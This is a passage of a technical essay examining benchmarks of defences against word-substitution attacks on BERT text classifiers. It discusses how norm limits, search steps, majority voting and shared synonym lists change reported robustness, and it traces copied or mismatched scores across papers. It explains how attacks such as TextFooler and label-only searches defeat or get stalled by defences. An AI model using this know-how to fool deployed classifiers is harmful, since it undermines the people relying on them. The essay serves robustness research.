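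That limit is the perturbation norm. PGD-K and FreeLB both add a shift δ to the word vectors X of a training text and search for the shift that does most to increase the model's error, or loss L. They then adjust the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss at the shifted position:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

Here y is the correct label and ε is the maximum length, or norm, of the shift δ. The program searches for δ in several steps, each time moving it a distance α in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ is then longer than ε, the program shortens it to ε. PGD-K trains on the final shift, while FreeLB averages the training signal from all the steps.

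The norm and the number of steps together determine how far the search can go. If the search starts from zero, then after t steps

‖δ‖ ≤ min(ε, t × α)

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, list the default settings of TextDefender, the code library that Li and colleagues released. The defaults include five steps of 0.03, so the search can move at most 0.15 from its starting point. A norm limit of 1 never restricts that search, while a limit of 0.01 stops it within the first step, and the other four steps can barely take it further.

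Li and colleagues varied the norm for PGD-K and FreeLB in an ablation, an experiment that changes one component at a time. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

| Norm ε | PGD-K clean | PGD-K TF | PGD-K BA | FreeLB clean | FreeLB TF | FreeLB BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
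| No limit | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

PGD-K scores 24.8% under TextFooler in the main results, ahead of only the undefended model. With a norm of 1 it reaches 45.2%, which would put it second to FreeLB++. (The ablation also lists an attack success rate of 55.3% for this run. With 95.2% clean accuracy, that would imply about 42.6% accuracy under attack, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. PGD-K would be second either way.)

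FreeLB++ leads PGD-K by 26.7 points in the main results. That lead splits into two parts:

51.5 − 24.8 = (51.5 − 45.2) + (45.2 − 24.8) = 6.3 + 20.4

About three-quarters of the gap between FreeLB++ and PGD-K disappears when PGD-K uses a larger norm. The remaining 6.3 points may not all be due to the method either, because Li and colleagues also carefully chose the number of steps for FreeLB++.

PGD-K with the larger norm also beats FreeLB++ under BERT-Attack, by 45.3% to 41.8%. It would be the better defence of the two if each were judged by the lower of its TextFooler and BERT-Attack scores, but the ablation table has no TextBugger results.

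The ablation also helps explain why FreeLB++ does so poorly under BERT-Attack. Raising FreeLB's norm from 0.01 to 1, the main change behind FreeLB++, adds 15.3 points under TextFooler but takes away 1.1 under BERT-Attack, so it seems to help only against TextFooler. This is not a general effect of larger norms, because PGD-K gains from one under both attacks.

### Why settings for clean accuracy can fail under attack

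FreeLB's original settings were not meant to stop attackers. In *FreeLB* (2019), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues set aside the security benefits of adversarial training to study its effect on ordinary accuracy. They raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. For this purpose, the shifts to the vectors only need to keep the model from relying on tiny details of the training texts, whereas a word swap can move the vectors much further.

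Li and colleagues removed the norm limit from PGD-K and FreeLB and varied the number of steps. Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps for both methods, while accuracy under attack peaked at 10 steps for PGD-K and 30 for FreeLB. Researchers who tuned for clean accuracy would stop at 5 steps and miss the more robust versions. Li and colleagues used 30 steps for FreeLB++ on AG News.

They suggest that a short search covers too little of the space around each text to prepare the model for a strong attack. They also suggest that a very long search harms the model by training it on shifted texts that no longer resemble the originals. Both kinds of accuracy eventually fell as they added steps.

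In later experiments, larger shifts also helped under attack, but the effect on clean accuracy was different. In *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) increased the step size on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Robustness rose but clean accuracy fell, and training failed to converge when the shifts became too large. With the total distance of the search fixed at 0.4, the number of steps still affected robustness, and five or six steps worked best.

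They also compared PGD with FreeLB under the same training settings. On AG News, PGD scored 37.2% under TextFooler and FreeLB scored 32.3%, whereas FreeLB was ahead by 6.8 points in Li and colleagues' main results. Undefended BERT scored about the same in the two papers (20.5% and 19.1%), so the reversal probably comes from the training settings rather than from a much easier or harder attack.

### The case for the original settings

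Li and colleagues defend their choice only briefly, saying that their reproductions follow the original papers and that they want a reproducible benchmark. There is a reasonable case for this, since the original settings define the method that its designers published, and anyone can look them up. Retuning ten defences would take a lot of work, and readers would have to trust that the testers had put equal effort into each one. Li and colleagues also gave their altered version of FreeLB a new name and published the ablation, without which readers could not see how much PGD-K had to gain.

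The argument works best when the original paper has the same task and goal, which was often not the case here. The FreeLB paper has no experiments on AG News or IMDB. Li and colleagues cite it for a typical norm of 0.01, but its list of best settings gives that value only for WNLI, a pronoun resolution task. For the other eight GLUE tasks, the norms range from 0.15 to 0.6, with two or three steps. PGD came from image classification, where the shifts apply to pixels. Li and colleagues do not state the norms behind their main results, although the TextFooler scores for both methods are closest to the ablation's scores at 0.01.

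Their results support the claim that adversarial training can be among the strongest defences, since PGD-K and FreeLB improve greatly when trained with larger shifts of the word vectors. The results give much weaker support for ranking FreeLB++ above methods that nobody retuned. TA-VAT and InfoBERT also train against bounded shifts and might gain as much from larger ones as PGD-K did, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

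Researchers still run FreeLB with settings chosen for clean accuracy. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) uses FreeLB as a robustness baseline with norms from 0.15 to 0.6 and three steps, following the original paper. Wang and Lin ran PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT with TextDefender's defaults, but tried five strengths of label smoothing, another defence, which makes the model less confident.

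A fairer approach is to give each defence the same tuning effort. *SORA* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, keeps the baselines' original settings on the established datasets they were designed for. It also reports spending at least as much time on the hyperparameter search for many of the baselines as for its own method. In a text benchmark, this would mean tuning every defence for accuracy under attack on a development set, with the same number of trials for each.

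### What the common setting left open

The benchmark fixed the underlying model, the datasets, the three attacks and the four limits on them. It did not specify how to train each defence, and its written limits do not fully specify the attacks. Later work shows how much setups can still differ as a result.

In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) used the same limits on similarity, synonyms and changed words for IMDB and built several of their baselines with TextDefender, but their scores are very different.

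| IMDB | Li and colleagues | Zhu, Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT, TextFooler | 10.3% | 30.7% |
| DNE, TextFooler | 28.0% | 14.9% |
| Undefended BERT, TextBugger | 5.3% | 38.9% |
| DNE, TextBugger | 26.5% | 17.4% |

DNE clearly helps in one paper but hurts in the other. Zhu, Gu and colleagues do not mention a query cap, but having no cap could only strengthen the attack, so it cannot explain why undefended BERT did better in their test. They also cut reviews off at a length of 200, which may have affected the result, but the published settings are not enough to explain the disagreement.

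The FreeLB++ results show the effect of training choices more directly because the attack stays the same. Under TextFooler on IMDB, FreeLB++ scored 39.5% with 10 search steps during training, 49.8% with 30 and 50.2% with 50. A paper that used FreeLB++ as a baseline could therefore report a score about ten points lower by training with 10 steps instead of 30.

Wang and Lin extended Li and colleagues' benchmark, which they considered too limited because it covered only two classification datasets and defences from before 2021. They added tasks, models and defences, and attacked entire test sets instead of samples. They ran TextFooler and TextBugger with TextAttack's default settings, which for TextFooler don't cap how many words can change. On SST-2, FreeLB scores 8.6% under TextFooler in their results and 42.7% in those of Zhu, Gu and colleagues, who capped changes at 15% of the words. The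 two papers also used different versions of the dataset and different training settings for FreeLB, so the cap alone may not account for the 34-point gap.

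## SAFER: one defence with three scores under the same attack

Li and colleagues report three accuracies for SAFER, a randomised-smoothing defence, under TextFooler on AG News. SAFER scores 31.8% in their main results, 46.6% when it has access to the attacker's synonyms, and 78.6% when it combines its predictions by majority vote. At 31.8%, it ties for fifth place among the benchmark's eleven defences. At 46.6% it would be second, and at 78.6% it would lead by 27 points.

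### How SAFER classifies a text

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, wanted a robustness guarantee that would work for large models such as BERT. Interval bounds work poorly there because they widen as they pass through the layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for them on BERT. SAFER needs only the model's answers, so it works with any classifier:

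1. Each word x has a replacement set P_x of up to 100 words. They are the closest of all the words that a chain of synonyms connects to x.
2. SAFER makes a copy of the text by replacing every word with a random member of its set.
3. The classifier labels the copy.
4. After many copies, SAFER returns the label with the most votes.

Ye and colleagues also train the classifier on such copies so that it learns to handle odd wording. SAFER outputs the label c with the highest g(X, c), the probability that the classifier assigns c to a random copy of text X.

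### What the guarantee covers

If an attacker swaps the word x for its synonym x′, SAFER draws replacements from P_x′ instead of P_x. When the two sets share most of their members, most of the random copies could have come from either text, so the vote cannot shift much.

Ye and colleagues turn this into a bound. They first fix a synonym set S_x for each word, which holds every word with a similarity of at least 0.8. They then find the smallest overlap that a permitted swap can produce:

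q_x = min over x′ in S_x of |P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x|

If the attacker may change R words, they multiply the R smallest overlaps in the text and subtract the product from 1. They prove that no permitted attack can move any label's share of the vote by more than the result, q_X. SAFER therefore certifies a text when

g(X, correct label) − g(X, runner-up) − 2q_X > 0

The factor of 2 is there because an attack might take votes from the correct label and give them to the runner-up.

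Suppose a review has only two words with overlaps below 1, and their overlaps are 0.9 and 0.95. Then q_X = 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. If 80% of the copies vote "positive" and 20% "negative", the gap of 0.6 is larger than 2q_X = 0.29, so SAFER certifies the review. If both overlaps were 0.8, 2q_X would be 0.72 and SAFER would not certify the review, although it might still be robust. In practice, SAFER estimates the vote shares from 5,000 copies, so Ye and colleagues also subtract an allowance for sampling error, which is about 0.046 for two labels.

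In SAFER's experiments the attacker may change every word, but a bound holds more easily when groups of synonyms are small. If chains of synonyms connect fewer than 100 words, every word in the group has the same replacement set, so swapping one for another has no effect on the vote.

Large groups are harder. When Jia and colleagues linked neighbouring words into chains, 19,122 of their 50,000 words fell into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Capping the replacement set keeps SAFER from drawing on a whole group of that size, but it also lowers the overlaps. Ye and colleagues tried several caps on IMDB with a convolutional network:

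| Maximum replacements per word | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

With 1,000 replacements, SAFER can certify nearly every text it classifies correctly, but it classifies far fewer correctly. The causal-intervention paper similarly criticises SAFER's random replacements for connecting unrelated words. In that paper's tests, SAFER gained some robustness, but its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

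SAFER with BERT certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. Ye and colleagues infer that its accuracy under attack must be at least that high, whereas TextFooler cut undefended BERT's accuracy to 20.1%. The inference holds only for attacks that draw their substitutes from S_x. TextFooler can use words outside S_x, so SAFER's score of 39.5% on IMDB in Li and colleagues' benchmark does not contradict the proof.

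### What knowing the attacker's synonyms is worth

In the main benchmark, the attackers took synonyms from the adjusted word vectors that TextFooler uses, while the defenders had to use ordinary word vectors. Li and colleagues then gave three defences the attackers' synonyms and reran the attacks on AG News.

| Defence | Synonyms | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Separate | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% |
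| SAFER | Shared | 93.8% | 46.6% | 55.4% |
| DNE | Separate | 93.9% | 28.7% | 28.2% |
| DNE | Shared | 93.4% | 44.9% | 42.2% |
| ASCC | Separate | 92.3% | 28.2% | 37.0% |
| ASCC | Shared | 91.4% | 39.0% | 44.2% |

Under TextFooler, sharing the attacker's synonyms adds 14.8 points for SAFER, 16.2 for DNE and 10.8 for ASCC, and lowers clean accuracy by less than a point. The three defences stay in the same order, but their ranking against other defences changes a good deal. Any one of them would rank second under TextFooler if it alone had the attacker's synonyms. ASCC would rise from tenth place, although it would lead the next defence by only 0.4 points. Comparing one of these methods, trained on the attacker's synonyms, with a method that uses no synonym list could easily make the wrong one look better.

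Even the separate lists overlap substantially. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also have entries in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contains 73% of the defender's synonyms. The 31.8% score therefore applies to a defender who partly knows the attacker's vocabulary. SAFER might do worse against substitutes from an unrelated source.

### Why a certificate names its synonyms

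A proof that no permitted change can alter the label must define which changes are permitted. Interval bounds need a list of each word's substitutes to draw a box around them, and SAFER needs the list to calculate the overlaps.

Jia and colleagues had another reason to fix the list in advance. In the original genetic attack, each swap could allow or rule out later ones, which made the set of reachable texts hard to define. The attacker could also replace the same word repeatedly, so that the replacements drifted from its original meaning. They therefore defined the permitted substitutes relative to the original sentence and allowed one swap per word. They also trained their models on a wider set of substitutes than they used in testing, so that the models would not depend on the exact filter.

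*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, because defenders cannot limit the words an attacker uses. BERT-Attack, for example, has no fixed synonym list for a defender to know. Li and colleagues recommend withholding the attacker's synonyms from the defender in future comparisons for the same reason.

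A certificate is a conditional claim and makes no prediction about attackers. If an attacker uses a word that is not on the substitution list, the certificate is still true but does not apply. *Text-CRS* (2023) similarly says that, with randomised smoothing in general, the label provably stays the same as long as the change is within a certain bound.

Zeng and colleagues' method, RanMASK, also has a bound, but of a different kind. It replaces a random share of the words with a mask symbol, classifies many copies masked this way and takes a vote. If an attacker has changed only a few words, most copies hide some or all of them. The certificate covers any change to at most d words, including misspellings, and needs no synonym list.

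For a text of h words, of which each copy keeps k, the chance that a copy contains at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. RanMASK certifies the text if p − βΔ > 0.5. Here p is the correct label's share of the vote, and β is its share among the copies that keep at least one of the positions the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues found that β was close to p on average, so they use p for both.

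When RanMASK masks 90% of the words in a 40-word story, each copy keeps 4 words, and Δ is 0.43 for an attacker who changes 5 words. RanMASK then needs about 87% of the vote to certify the story. When it masks only 5%, each copy keeps 38 words, and Δ is 0.95 for a single changed word. RanMASK cannot certify the story against that one change, even with 100% of the vote.

Averaging β over random positions makes the certificate less strict than it appears, because a real attacker would choose the positions. Setting β to 1 would be safe whichever positions the attacker chose, and would raise the required share in the 90% case from 87% to 93%.

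With 90% masking, Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of their AG News texts against any change to 5 words. SAFER's certificate covers changes to every word, provided that the substitutes are on its list. Neither certificate covers everything the benchmark allows, because TextFooler may change about 13 words in an average news story and can use words that aren't on SAFER's list. The complaint about realism is stronger against attack experiments, where a shared list gives some defences an advantage over others. A certificate only needs to come with its list, so that readers can judge how many plausible substitutes are missing.

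### How voting stops a greedy search

The published version of SAFER takes a vote. For their main results, Li and colleagues instead averaged the logits, the raw scores a model computes before turning them into probabilities. They used 100 copies of each text on AG News. The scores of 31.8% and 46.6% therefore belong to a modified SAFER, and the original proof does not directly apply to it because that proof is about shares of the vote.

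They also report what happens with voting. These are the accuracies under TextFooler on AG News, where undefended BERT scores 19.1%:

| Defence | Averaged logits | Majority vote | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% | 46.8 |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 21.5% | 68.6% | 47.1 |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 37.9% | 47.9% | 10.0 |

RanMASK with 90% masking is the best of the three with averaging and the worst with voting.

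An invented example shows how voting can produce such gains without making the classifier harder to fool. Suppose SAFER makes five copies of a sports story. The table gives each copy's margin, the logit for "sports" minus the logit for the highest-scoring other class, "business". A copy votes for "sports" if its margin is positive. The attacker has two swaps available, one that lowers every margin by 1.5 and another that lowers every margin by 1.8.

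| Text | Margins of the five copies | Average margin | Votes for "sports" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 | 3.0 | 5 |
| First swap only | 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Second swap only | 2.2, 1.7, 1.2, 0.7, 0.2 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Both swaps | 0.7, 0.2, −0.3, −0.8, −1.3 | −0.3 | 2 |

If SAFER averages the logits, the first swap lowers the margin, so the attacker keeps it and succeeds by adding the second. If SAFER takes a vote, the result is 5–0 after either swap alone, so TextFooler's search finds no improvement, abandons the word and never tries the two swaps together. Both swaps together would also fool the voting version, by three votes to two. The worst-case accuracy W(d) is the same for both versions, but the measured accuracy A(d, c) is much further above it for the voting version.

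Voting also disrupts TextFooler's ranking of the words. If every deletion leaves the vote unanimous, all the words seem equally unimportant, so their order is arbitrary. Jin and colleagues tested a random order and found that this change alone makes the attack much weaker.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in the journal version of the RanMASK paper, measured the entropy of the votes when TextFooler began its attack. Entropy is zero when all the votes go to one label and rises as they spread more evenly. The average was 0.006 for SAFER, 0.025 for RanMASK with 5% masking and 0.587 with 90% masking. If these are shares of 100 votes, a single dissenting vote would give an entropy of 0.056, so SAFER's vote must have been unanimous on at least 89% of the texts. The pattern fits the explanation well, since voting helps most where the copies nearly always agree.

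The gains are also hard to reconcile with the certificates. RanMASK with 5% masking certifies almost nothing, while the 90% version certifies most texts against five changed words. With voting, though, the 5% version beats the 90% version by more than 20 points. Zeng and colleagues warn that tuning the masking rate by its voting score could lead to the wrong setting.

Voting does not always raise the score. On IMDB, with 30% masking and RoBERTa (a later relative of BERT) as the underlying model, RanMASK scored 18.0% under TextFooler with voting and 23.5% with averaging.

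### Where the 78.6% probably came from

The experiments behind the 31.8% and 78.6% figures probably differed in more than voting, although Li and colleagues present it as the only difference. The June 2021 version of the RanMASK paper, which shares four authors with the benchmark, already gives 78.6% for SAFER with voting and 68.6% for RanMASK with 5% masking. The attack success rates in the journal version, 17.6% and 26.9%, also match the benchmark's.

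Other figures also suggest this. An accuracy under attack of 78.6% and an attack success rate of 17.6% imply a clean accuracy of 78.6 / 0.824 = 95.4%. The RanMASK paper reports that figure, whereas the benchmark lists 94.3%.

If Li and colleagues reused the scores, the comparison reflects several changes at once. In the RanMASK experiment, SAFER used TextFooler's own synonyms, and the attack was stronger, cutting undefended BERT's accuracy to 5.6%. The benchmark has no separate entry for SAFER with both voting and shared synonyms, and the 78.6% score may actually be that result.

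Voting still has a very large effect. In the RanMASK paper's table, it raises SAFER's score from 26.1% to 78.6% and that of RanMASK with 5% masking from 13.2% to 68.6%. These gains of more than 50 points are better evidence than the benchmark's, because the synonyms and the undefended baseline are the same with and without voting.

### Attacks that need only the label

A decision-based attacker doesn't need the score to fall gradually. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, start with a heavily altered text and work backwards:

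1. The attacker replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, up to a limit of 30% of the words.
2. The attacker then restores original words one at a time, as long as the label stays wrong.
3. A genetic search looks for better synonyms for the words that remain changed, to bring the text as close as possible to the original.

In the sports example, an attacker who happened to make both swaps at the start would see the label change immediately, so the intermediate 5–0 votes would not matter.

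Zeng and colleagues say that voting forces attackers to use decision-based methods, and they cite this one, but all three attacks in their experiments are score-based. Li and colleagues note a lack of effective attacks on voting defences. The high voting scores therefore come from attacks that both papers consider poorly suited to testing these defences.

Later evidence is mostly indirect. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) tested a model that masks words at random and averages its results over several masked copies of the text. The model was most robust with one copy and became less robust as the number of copies rose. The paper concludes that much of the robustness came from making the model's scores harder for the attacker to interpret. With one random copy, the attacker cannot tell whether a score fell because of a word swap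 or by chance, and averaging removes that noise. Li and colleagues averaged 100 copies on AG News but only 16 on IMDB, so noise may have protected SAFER more on IMDB, where it ranked second under TextFooler.

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that RanMASK kept only 19.8% accuracy on AG News under MAYA, an attack that can rewrite whole phrases as well as single words. This fits Zeng and colleagues' warning that SAFER would do much worse against attacks that change several words at once. But MAYA may have succeeded because it can make a wider range of edits, so the result is weak evidence about searching with labels alone.

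Even a direct test with Maheshwary and colleagues' method might overstate SAFER's robustness. The attack begins with random synonyms, and SAFER trains its classifier on texts full of random synonyms, so this first step might seldom change the label even when a well-chosen pair of swaps would. A simple additional test would be to give the voting version of SAFER the altered texts that fool the averaging version. Hiding the scores would not help there, because the attacker would already have finished searching. *Q-FAKER* (2025) goes further and uses no output from the target to build its attack. It produces one altered sentence with the help of a different model and tries it once.

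### The case for voting

Many deployed classifiers return only a label. *TextDecepter* (2020) argues that label-only attacks matter in practice because confidence scores are easy to hide. An attacker on such a system never sees an averaged logit, so the 31.8% for SAFER was measured against an attacker with more information than a real one would have. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging for research that aims to show a defence works, but expect voting to improve protection considerably in real applications.

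Voting may also make the classifier itself more robust, because it limits the influence of any single copy. If four copies have margins of 3 and the fifth has a margin of −13, the average is −0.2 and the classifier is wrong, but the vote is still 4–1 for the correct label. Some of the gain from voting could therefore be real, but we cannot tell how much from TextFooler's results.

However, any classifier can be set up to return only labels. Undefended BERT would also look much stronger under TextFooler if its scores were hidden, but that would not count as a new defence. Hiding the scores does not make ordinary models safe either, since Maheshwary and colleagues report higher success rates from labels alone than earlier attacks had achieved. To show that voting is worth using in a label-only system, researchers would need to compare SAFER with an undefended BERT that also returns only labels,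 under an attack designed for that setting.

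## A 2025 results table that combines numbers from different tests

SAFER does far worse in a 2025 table of defences than in any of the tests above. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) list it at 9.5% on IMDB under TextFooler, last of twelve defences and slightly below undefended BERT. Their own method, GBM (Growth Bound Matrix), comes first with 90.6%, 6.2 points above Text-CRS.

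Each entry M_ij of a growth bound matrix (GBM) is an upper limit on how fast output i of a network can change when component j of its input changes. GBM training minimises (1 − β) × (the usual classification loss) + β × (the sum of all M_ij), to make the network's outputs less sensitive to small shifts in the word vectors.

The scores in this table seem to come from at least three different tests, but a ranking like this is valid only if every row comes from the same test.

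### Tracing the rows

Eleven of the thirteen rows have a counterpart in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, in per cent.

| Row | Clean, Bouri and Saoud | Clean, Li and colleagues | TextFooler, Bouri and Saoud | TextFooler, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 92.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| MixADA | 91.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
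| PGD-K | 93.2 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| FreeLB | 93.0 | 93.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 |
| TA-VAT | 93.0 | 93.0 | 28.0 | 28.2 |
| InfoBERT | 92.0 | 92.0 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| DNE | 90.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| ASCC | 87.8 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| SAFER | 93.5 | 91.5 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| RanMASK | 93.2 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| Text-CRS | 91.5 | not tested | 84.4 | not tested |
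| GBM | 92.1 | not tested | 90.6 | not tested |

Seven of the eleven scores under attack match exactly, and three more match after rounding to a whole number. Only SAFER's is different.

Bouri and Saoud very likely copied these rows, because two separate runs would be unlikely to match to the decimal on so many models. This is an inference, since neither the main text nor the appendix of the GBM paper gives the source of the rows. The table cites a paper beside each defence, but these are the papers that introduced the methods, and those for PGD-K and FreeLB have no IMDB results.

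Bouri and Saoud also cannot have retested every row on the 500 reviews they used for GBM, because a score on 500 reviews must be a multiple of 0.2%. Undefended BERT's 10.3% would be 51.5 reviews, and FreeLB++'s 45.3% would be 226.5. Both scores are possible on the 1,000 reviews that Li and colleagues used.

So the matching rows probably describe an attacker who could change at most 10% of a review's words. Bouri and Saoud ran TextFooler with its default parameters, which set no such cap.

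### The Text-CRS score

*Text-CRS* introduced a randomised-smoothing defence that covers inserted, deleted and reordered words as well as synonyms. To test it against TextFooler, its developers first attacked an undefended model and collected, for each dataset, 1,000 altered texts that fooled it. They then gave 500 of these to Text-CRS and measured the share it classified correctly with a certificate. For BERT on IMDB, this was 84.4%, the figure in the GBM paper's table. The undefended model scored 0% because the test contained only texts that had already fooled it.

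TextFooler never queried Text-CRS in this test, so it could not search for words that would fool that defence. Li and colleagues instead let the attacker query each defence and choose words based on the results. *MaskPure* (2024) draws the same distinction and describes generating new adversarial texts for every defence as more challenging than using one original set for all of them.

Other features of the test could raise or lower the score. Requiring a certificate can only lower it, because Text-CRS may classify a text correctly without being able to certify it. The test left out the reviews that TextFooler had failed to break, which made it harder. It presumably also left out those that the undefended model misclassified before any attack, which made it easier. The certificate covers further changes to the altered review, not the changes that TextFooler had already made.

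The Text-CRS paper also reports certified accuracy on 500 unmodified reviews, which helps show how hard the altered ones were. It includes SAFER and CISS, the causal-intervention method.

| Defence (BERT, IMDB) | Certified, unmodified reviews | Certified, altered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Text-CRS | 89.6% | 84.4% |
| SAFER | 86.4% | 83.8% |
| CISS | 84.8% | 25.6% |

The figures for unmodified reviews are each method's best across three noise levels. CISS did very badly on the altered reviews, so transferred examples can still fool a defence that the attacker never saw. The test was mild for SAFER and Text-CRS, however.

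The GBM paper's table lists Text-CRS's clean accuracy as 91.5%, which matches the 91.52% that the undefended model scored on ordinary reviews. The clean accuracy and the accuracy under TextFooler come from different models and different sets of texts, so the seven-point gap between them does not measure how much TextFooler lowers Text-CRS's accuracy.

### GBM's own test

Bouri and Saoud say they sampled 500 reviews for a fair comparison with Text-CRS. Their sample is the same size as the Text-CRS test but differs in content, because they drew ordinary reviews from the test set. Their description suggests that TextFooler attacked the GBM model directly, although it doesn't quite rule out that the altered texts were made against another model.

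If the attack was direct, GBM's result is remarkable. The model's accuracy was 92.1% on clean reviews and 90.6% under attack, so TextFooler succeeded on only about 1.6% of the reviews the model had classified correctly, compared with 88.8% for Li and colleagues' undefended BERT.

GBM may really be that robust, but in the same paper, accuracy under TextFooler was much lower, at 52.6%, when Bouri and Saoud applied GBM to S4, a network design for long sequences. The two results are only loosely comparable because S4 used simpler word vectors and the attack settings may have differed.

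A bigger problem is the lack of a control. GBM's "BERT" model keeps BERT frozen and trains a smaller classifier on the vectors it produces, whereas Li and colleagues trained BERT itself. If the 10.3% for undefended BERT comes from their benchmark, it doesn't show how GBM's network would perform without GBM. TextFooler might cut that network's accuracy to 10% as well, in which case GBM would explain the improvement, or the attack might barely work on the network even without GBM.

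The paper also mixes up two kinds of score. Its introduction gives GBM's "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB as 84.3%, about 16.7 points above interval-bound training, but the results section lists these figures as accuracy under a particle-swarm attack. Accuracy under an attack doesn't certify robustness, so the label makes the evidence sound much stronger than it is. Comparing GBM's accuracy under attack with Text-CRS's certified accuracy repeats the confusion.

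### SAFER at 9.5%, 39.5% and 83.8%

SAFER shows how far the choice of test can move a score. These are its results on IMDB under TextFooler, all with BERT:

| Source | Score | Reviews | Model that TextFooler attacked | What counts as a success for SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouri and Saoud | 9.5% | Not stated | Not stated | Correct label |
| Li and colleagues | 39.5% | 1,000 from the test set | SAFER | Correct label |
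| *Text-CRS* | 83.8% | 500 already altered | An undefended model | Correct label with a certificate |

The most important difference between the second and third rows is probably the model under attack. The teams also computed SAFER's answers differently. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 copies, while the Text-CRS developers took a vote among 20,000. Neither team gave SAFER the synonyms that TextFooler uses, so shared synonyms don't explain the gap.

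Other direct attacks on SAFER also produced scores well below 83.8%. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* reports 23.8% with TextAttack's default settings. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* reports 50.5% under limits taken from Li and colleagues.

None of these papers contains the 9.5% figure. Zeng and colleagues compared SAFER with RanMASK only on AG News, so their IMDB results aren't the source either. Bouri and Saoud may have run SAFER themselves, but not on the 500 reviews they used for GBM, because 9.5% of 500 is 47.5, which isn't a whole number of reviews.

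The 2025 table may also contain copying errors. Li and colleagues report that SAFER has a clean accuracy of 91.5% and an accuracy under attack of 39.5%, while the 2025 table lists 93.5% and 9.5%. Moving the 3 from the second number to the first, in place of the 1, would produce exactly that change. Two digits of RanMASK's clean accuracy may also have been swapped, since it is 92.3% in the benchmark and 93.2% in the 2025 table. This is guesswork, but a copying error would explain why the 2025 table ranks SAFER below undefended BERT, which it beat by 29 points in Li and colleagues' test and by 39 in *Fooling the Textual Fooler*.

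SAFER's rank in the GBM paper's table depends on which of the three numbers is used. It ranks last with 9.5%, but would rank fourth with 39.5% and third, just behind Text-CRS, with 83.8%.

### Which rows can be compared

The difference between two scores from different tests splits into two brackets, one for the defences and one for the tests. For Text-CRS and SAFER, readers can fill in both, because the Text-CRS paper tested the two together:

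84.4 − 9.5 = (84.4 − 83.8) + (83.8 − 9.5) = 0.6 + 74.3

The GBM paper's table puts Text-CRS 74.9 points ahead of SAFER. When both faced the same test, Text-CRS led by 0.6 points, or three reviews out of 500. The other 74.3 points come from the change of test and any mistake in SAFER's listed score of 9.5%. Even if that score were corrected to 39.5%, the change of test would still account for 44.3 points of the gap.

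For GBM and Text-CRS, the number in the middle is missing. Let x be the accuracy that Text-CRS would have under GBM's test:

90.6 − 84.4 = (90.6 − x) + (x − 84.4)

GBM would lead by 30.6 points if x were 60%, and trail by 0.4 if x were 91%. A large fall in Text-CRS's score seems more likely, because it nearly tied with SAFER on the transferred examples, and SAFER scored between 23.8% and 50.5% under direct attack. But Text-CRS takes a vote, as the published SAFER does, so its score could stay high merely because voting stalls TextFooler's search. The 6.2-point gap isn't evidence that GBM is the better defence, though it may well be, possibly by a much larger margin.

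GBM's 45.3-point lead over FreeLB++ also comes from comparing results from two different tests. The cap on changed words favours FreeLB++, because its attacker had to stay within one and GBM's did not. If GBM's 90.6% is accurate, a lead that large would probably remain under the same test.

The nine defences from MixADA to FreeLB++, leaving out SAFER, can be compared with one another and with undefended BERT, because the second bracket is zero for those rows, apart from rounding. But the benchmark tuned the defences unevenly, so PGD-K's 26.0% may reflect its training settings more than the method.

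### Earlier tables with copied scores

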